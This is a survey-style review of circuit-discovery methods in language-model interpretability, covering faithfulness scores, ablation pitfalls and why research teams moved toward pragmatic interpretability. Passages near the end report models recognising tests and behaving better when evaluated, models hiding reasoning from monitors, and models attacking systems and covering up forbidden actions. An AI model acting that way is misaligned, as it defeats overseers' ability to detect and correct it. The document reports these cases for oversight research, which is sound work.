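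The most serious problem appeared in a simplified IOI task, such as completing "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the search prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The intact model doesn't do this, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and many of the 77 runs that met the target loss found circuits that used the opposite-gender rule.

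Layer normalisation is part of the cause. As in self-repair, it magnifies whatever is left after a deletion, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Holding the normalisation divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger, but the circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this isn't a complete remedy.

There are good replies to Drori's evidence. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori accepts that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a simple choice of pronoun. One commenter on the post, however, reported that mean ablation usually gave smaller circuits. Drori also stresses that the evidence counts against the search procedure, not against training with sparse weights.

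Gao and colleagues have a stronger defence: they used one of their circuits to predict a failure correctly. The circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so longer lists should dilute the signal. Both the complete, unpruned model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the search had not optimised for that prediction. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* avoids the problem differently, by testing individual weights on the full training distribution, which leaves no narrow task for a search to exploit.

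Circuits built from learned features may have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained these transcoders on a toy model of logical operations whose mechanism is known. The transcoders could represent a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. If this happened in a language model, an attribution graph could show "Dallas" promoting "Austin" directly when the model had computed "Texas" first. A toy model can't show how often this happens in language models.

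### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

Another comment on Drori's post explains how such false circuits might arise and suggests a remedy. A search can delete large contributions that happen to cancel. Suppose the proposed circuit adds 2 to the logit difference, while outside it component A adds 3 and component B subtracts 3. The full model's logit difference is then 2.

| Ablated outside the circuit | Logit difference |
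|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | 5 |

The standard test ablates A and B together and produces a perfect match. The commenter proposes an adversarial test that ablates whichever combination of components outside the circuit raises the loss most. In practice, an optimiser adjusts this choice by gradient ascent. Here it would ablate only A, revealing that the circuit leaves out something large. The commenter adds that this method removes the need to freeze layer normalisation.

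This adversary looks for the worst subset outside the circuit, not inside it as Wang and colleagues' greedy search does. It can be too harsh, because with enough freedom it can break a sound circuit by exploiting noise in particular prompts, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts. The group developed the scheme for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. The idea is promising, but someone still has to test it on known circuits such as IOI.

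### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Faithfulness is also used to choose between candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured behaviour as the share on which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, except in a task about comparing years, where they counted valid answers. All the behaviour measurements used resampled activations.

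They ran four search methods up to 30 times each on four tasks, including IOI, and compared circuits from the same method. The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse behaviour:

| Search method | Faithfulness with resampling | With averages | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
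| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Masks learned by gradient descent | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would get half of the untied pairs wrong, so some of these scores are hardly better than chance. Using logit difference or a difference in probabilities instead of KL divergence gave similar results.

The misrankings under resampling matter less than their rate suggests, because the chosen circuit's behaviour was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, so some of the misrankings must be noise. KL divergence and agreement on the top answer also measure different things, so they will sometimes rank nearly equal circuits differently. The rates for averages and zeros are high partly because the faithfulness test and the behaviour test used different replacement values in those cases.

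But noise can't explain everything. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped parts of known circuits for other parts of the model. On the task about years, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation gave the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

They attribute the reversals to the replacement values, which change the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. To check this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits that clearly differed in behaviour and restored some of the intact model's signals on the connections excluded from both circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair and counted a selection as successful only if it also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They found a successful selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections, typically the inputs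 to a single component, was enough.

The small restorations are more persuasive than the large ones, because restoring 80% brings both circuits close to the full model and may return information that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score. They also acknowledge that their measure of behaviour depends on resampling, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness is an unreliable way to choose between circuits with similar scores, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring circuit is wrong.

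### Circuits small enough to test exhaustively

Wang and colleagues had to sample subsets because their circuit had too many to test. A circuit with 13 connections has only 8,192 subsets, so all of them can be tested. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026) obtains circuits this small by retraining the model. The procedure repeatedly cuts the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights until the output again resembles the original model's. It undoes any cut that harms performance on the task or general language modelling too much.

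Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of about 8 on average. For the 19 circuits with 13 connections or fewer, testing every subset of connections showed that 11 contained no smaller circuit that still did the task. Most of the other eight could lose one to three connections and still do it, but in the worst case 3 of the 12 connections were enough.

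Removing the connections two at a time was also feasible. Each of the 48 circuits tested this way contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. Removing connections one at a time therefore misses some interactions, even in a circuit of three connections.

These circuits, however, belong to an altered model, which chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the method kept 24 heads. Seventeen of these are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, including all three name movers, but three of the eight backups are missing. This is expected, because the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't need backups. In the example with two parallel sub-circuits, the method would return only C₁. Exhaustive testing can therefore prove that a circuit is as small as possible even when the circuit is incomplete.

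### Judging a published circuit

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Find out whether the paper claims that the components matter, that they suffice, or that they run a particular algorithm.
2. See whether the test matches the claim. A circuit of connections needs a test that cuts connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies.
3. Look up how the authors calculated the score: the replacement values, the score with everything ablated, and whether they averaged before or after dividing.
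4. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used 100 for each of its 75 circuits, and every circuit beat all of its random rivals. This is a necessary check but an easy one, because random connections often don't link up. A simple circuit chosen by hand, like the 13 heads for IOI, is a harder rival.
5. Ask for the spread across prompts and the worst cases as well as the mean. A score well above 100% is a warning too.
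6. Repeat the test with a different kind of replacement value.
7. Remove the circuit from the model, and compare the damage with that from removing an equally large random set. Senthil Kumar's IOI circuits lowered accuracy from 99% to 52%, while random sets lowered it to 98%.
8. Remove parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, including subsets that a search has chosen to make the two disagree. For components outside the circuit, try ablating some and leaving others alone.
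9. Run the same search on a nonsense task. If it finds an equally small and accurate circuit there, its success on the real task is weak evidence.
10. Compare what each component does inside the circuit with what it does in the intact model, and test the stated algorithm by swapping activations that should be interchangeable.
11. Use the explanation to predict a mistake that nobody has yet observed, then run the complete model to see whether it makes it.

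## How far a circuit finding reaches and what it is good for

A circuit that passes all of these checks still describes one model on one set of prompts. People who want to use it usually assume more, for example that it will explain new prompts of the same kind, or that editing it won't damage unrelated abilities. Several studies from 2026 tested such assumptions, and few of the assumptions held up well.

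### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same units appear in it across different prompts for one task. It is specific if ablating it hurts performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

The study covered six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every unit with the gradient method EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The units were attention heads and whole MLP layers in one version of the experiment, and single neurons in the other. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. The researchers then set the circuit's activations to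 zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

In circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the same components recur from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's circuit damages a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. Neurons recur less across prompts, but removing a task's own neuron circuit damages that task more than removing another task's does. A different scoring method gave the same contrast, though for heads and layers the effects of removing the two circuits differed by 5.4 points.

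The results in the first column are partly due to treating a whole MLP layer as one unit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 23 units. In the circuits that EAP-IG found for the two Gemma models, over 93% of the units were MLP layers. Any two circuits that each contain 21 of the 26 layers must share at least 16 of them, and a model without most of its MLP layers will fail at almost any task. The result is therefore a strong warning about circuits made mostly of MLP layers, but a weaker one about circuits made only of attention heads, such as the 26 heads for IOI.

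Some attention heads are general-purpose too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text token, and the other two attend to whatever tokens are relevant, regardless of the task. For most tasks, knocking out only the components that one circuit had and another lacked hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

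These findings complicate an older argument. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share 78% of their heads, which the original study took as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. The shared heads may instead be parts that every task needs, and only a comparison with an unrelated task can separate the two explanations. Reusing general-purpose parts may help a model generalise, but makes it harder to change only one behaviour by editing the weights of a few layers.

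Building circuits from neurons doesn't solve the problem either. A neuron circuit for a task contains very little of what the model uses on any one prompt, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change the model's accuracy on IOI. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For heads and layers, the circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

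### Different connections, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of how Pythia models copy common and rare words, gives good reason not to treat low overlap between circuits as evidence of separate mechanisms, though researchers often do. It used ACDC to find circuits for four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three runs for each.

Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, averaging 0.385 versus 0.366 in the largest model. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models, but it was only 8–55 connections in circuits of 400 to 3,600, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections found appeared under every condition. Someone who looked only at the lists of connections could easily conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare words.

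The functional tests suggested the opposite. Adding the connections found for only one band to the common core raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as it did on that band. Only 1–2% of these connections appeared in all three runs. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The team also swapped internal activations between rare and common words and found that the model could use either.

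This null result is informative only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task where one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised pair. Knockouts confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the same procedure found circuits that differed in function. The procedure could still have missed an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a single component.

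The way researchers score circuits can hide the differences between them. Some tests keep every output of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 points over keeping only the chosen connections, and it made quite different circuits look equally good. The study recommends testing only the chosen connections, repeating the search, and keeping the connections that most runs select. Keeping those connections improved accuracy by about 5 points.

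### One task name, several mechanisms

A circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model uses separately. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced such circuits on purpose by mixing prompts from two tasks. One pair combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, and then has to name the object in a given box. All the circuits contained the top 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference:

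| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely two circuits combined, but this can't be seen from its faithfulness scores.

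Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of people or items, or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each. They tested each circuit on related variants and counted a failure only if it fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants divided as follows:

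| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The failure could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The one-way pairs are harder to interpret. "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" also found one-way transfer. In its largest model, rare-word circuits scored 92.1% on common words, but common-word circuits scored only 71.7% on rare ones. That study attributes the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain the results of Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits of equal size. But fixing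 the size may cut off a connection that contributes little on one variant and a lot on another, even if the mechanism is the same.

They propose to fix this by sorting the prompts before searching for a circuit. They score every connection on every prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. The method separated different tasks cleanly, and it mostly kept the variants apart in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. But the circuits clearly divided the variants between them in only four of those seven pairs, and circuits from random groups showed some division in two of them. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test, and these results support about that much.

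The two studies are compatible. The computation sometimes changed when the grammar or the position of the answer changed, but not when word frequency did. A circuit found on one template may well hold for new words in that template, but a researcher should test it again before claiming it covers the whole task.

### An overlap that came from breaking ties

Comparing circuits between models is even harder. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in its circuit.

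The two lists had an overlap of 0.666, but this came mostly from how the program broke ties, so it is weak evidence that both models rely on mostly the same heads. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took tied heads in numerical order, which tended to fill both lists with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models, the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

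The lower figure doesn't show that the models use different algorithms. Head numbers have no fixed meaning, so the same function can be in different places in two separately trained models. In one pair of examples that Sheng and Fu traced, both models went through broadly the same steps from reading the proof to writing the answer, but used different components.

When comparing circuits, a random baseline matters as much as the tie-breaking rule. Two searches on the same model produced groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. Sheng and Fu advise researchers to report the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with the threshold and the type of unit.

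Some of Sheng and Fu's findings were more robust. A few of the proofs combine two rules, such as proving "p and q" inside "(p and q) or r". The circuits for these combined proofs contained parts that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these parts from the sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. Circuits of whole layers lacked this kind of specificity. Sheng and Fu found it using much smaller units, in a setting where they knew the structure of every task. The 94% result shows that on at least one task the model hardly needed the extra parts.

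### Several explanations for one behaviour

More careful methods would remove some of this ambiguity, but perhaps not all of it. Méloux and colleagues, whose XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with hundreds of interpretations each, also worked in the opposite direction. "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" reports that they started from candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network where the intermediate values matched, and found that more than one algorithm fitted the same network.

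Different procedures can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. They give the same answer in all four cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by their intermediate values. This requires the researcher to know which values to look for and the network to represent them cleanly.

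The same problem can arise in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Sheng and Fu discuss, searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap between them, and found several that were faithful to the same task but shared few connections.

How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. If two circuits each capture part of one redundant mechanism, as seems to be the case in the Pythia models, either may be good enough to explain how the model copies a word. If they imply different answers on a new prompt, running the full model on that prompt will rule out at least one of them. Redundancy is a bigger problem for someone who wants to edit the model, because changing the parts in one circuit may leave the other working.

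### Finding failures and explaining them

Wang and colleagues used their IOI circuit to predict a failure. If the right name is repeated as well as the wrong one, the S-inhibition heads should receive conflicting signals. They tested this prediction with the extra sentence about Mary, which made GPT-2 small prefer "John" 23% of the time.

The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Anyone who knows that the right answer is the name that occurs once might think of repeating that name. The experiment is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show that spending weeks working out a circuit is a sensible way to look for failures.

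Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a more useful case. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The outputs alone don't show why. The added sentence might lead the model to identify a different answer as correct, or the model might still identify the right answer but fail to select it.

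The researchers traced the failure to attention. Features that detect harm affect the keys, and a refusal feature affects the queries. Together they lower the correct option's attention scores in the heads that would normally pick it out. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. This example is stronger than the IOI one because developers have practical reasons to understand when and how a model withholds an answer, and because the intervention tests a specific step in the explanation.

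Deleting the harmful sentence is a better way to get right answers, though, because it gives 100% and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The value of the analysis therefore has to come from what it explains. Comparing the refusal feature with a steering vector would also be useful. A steering vector is a direction that researchers get by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. Steering vectors are easy to compute and can work without any account of the circuit.

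When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. The researchers corrected for this without having to find a circuit. They subtracted a vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better.

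Internal analysis has a clearer advantage where a simple method can't distinguish two possibilities. If a developer trains a model to forget hazardous material and its test score falls, the knowledge may be gone or just hidden. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and found that most of the training methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. In their work, individual neurons helped to show how the methods do this and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training, again without a complete circuit.

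### Why two leading teams changed course

Because of results like these, some prominent researchers now think that finding full circuits is rarely worth the effort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The signatories included Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who helped develop and standardise circuits research methods.

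The team found the progress of ambitious work disappointing, including its own. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, tools and long chains of reasoning. A typical circuit explains only the choice of one token. Self-repair makes the results of knockouts harder to interpret. Learned features leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing, and the team saw no indication that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough to build for the most capable systems.

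It also concluded that researchers had been judging their progress by the wrong measures. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and compared them by how accurately they rebuilt activations, without knowing what a given error meant for understanding a model. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

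The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task as a stand-in for it, and tries simple methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. It still allows open-ended exploration out of curiosity, but aims to limit this to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the findings. The team prefers this approach partly because it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five. It calls full reverse engineering one bet among several, and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop.

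Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

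Lindsey notes that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to notice problems, and that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators need to know what information the model was acting on, and a detailed circuit for one token may not be the quickest way to find out.

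One alternative describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a description and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. Such checks matter because training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true ones.

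### The case for continuing

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will favor methods that score well, even if they explain nothing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to compete with methods that skip it, so the research that survives will be whatever beats those methods on a score. The post cites natural language autoencoders as an example, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

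DeepMind answers that the task can itself measure understanding. For example, in one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Making a falsifiable prediction about how a model will behave also counts as such a task. This answers much of the objection if teams choose these tasks even when easier ones are available.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted what the most important scientific breakthroughs would be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have planned their work around its later uses. This is a fair point about basic science, but it supports many kinds of speculative research equally, so it gives no particular reason to choose circuits.

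Cammarata gives a more specific reason to continue, which is that the work may soon get much easier. On this view, neurons are mostly readable already, so researchers can study the network directly instead of training a second model to untangle it. Cammarata's best example is InceptionV1, the image model from early circuits research, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. AI agents could then run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people never could.

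If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's objection about approximation error is much weaker, because a model's own neurons do not introduce any. The objections about self-repair and long chains of reasoning remain. Another problem is that a finding has to hold well beyond the prompts that produced it to serve the field's original purpose. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain, and perhaps anticipate, harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen.

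The consistency results are a serious obstacle here, even if Cammarata is right about single neurons. In the six tasks of "How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?", the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts typically made up less than a twentieth of any one prompt's circuit. Readable neurons would make each circuit easier to explain, but researchers might still need a new explanation for almost every prompt. Cheap AI labour could supply the explanations, though someone would still have to find the pattern in them that predicts what the model will do next.
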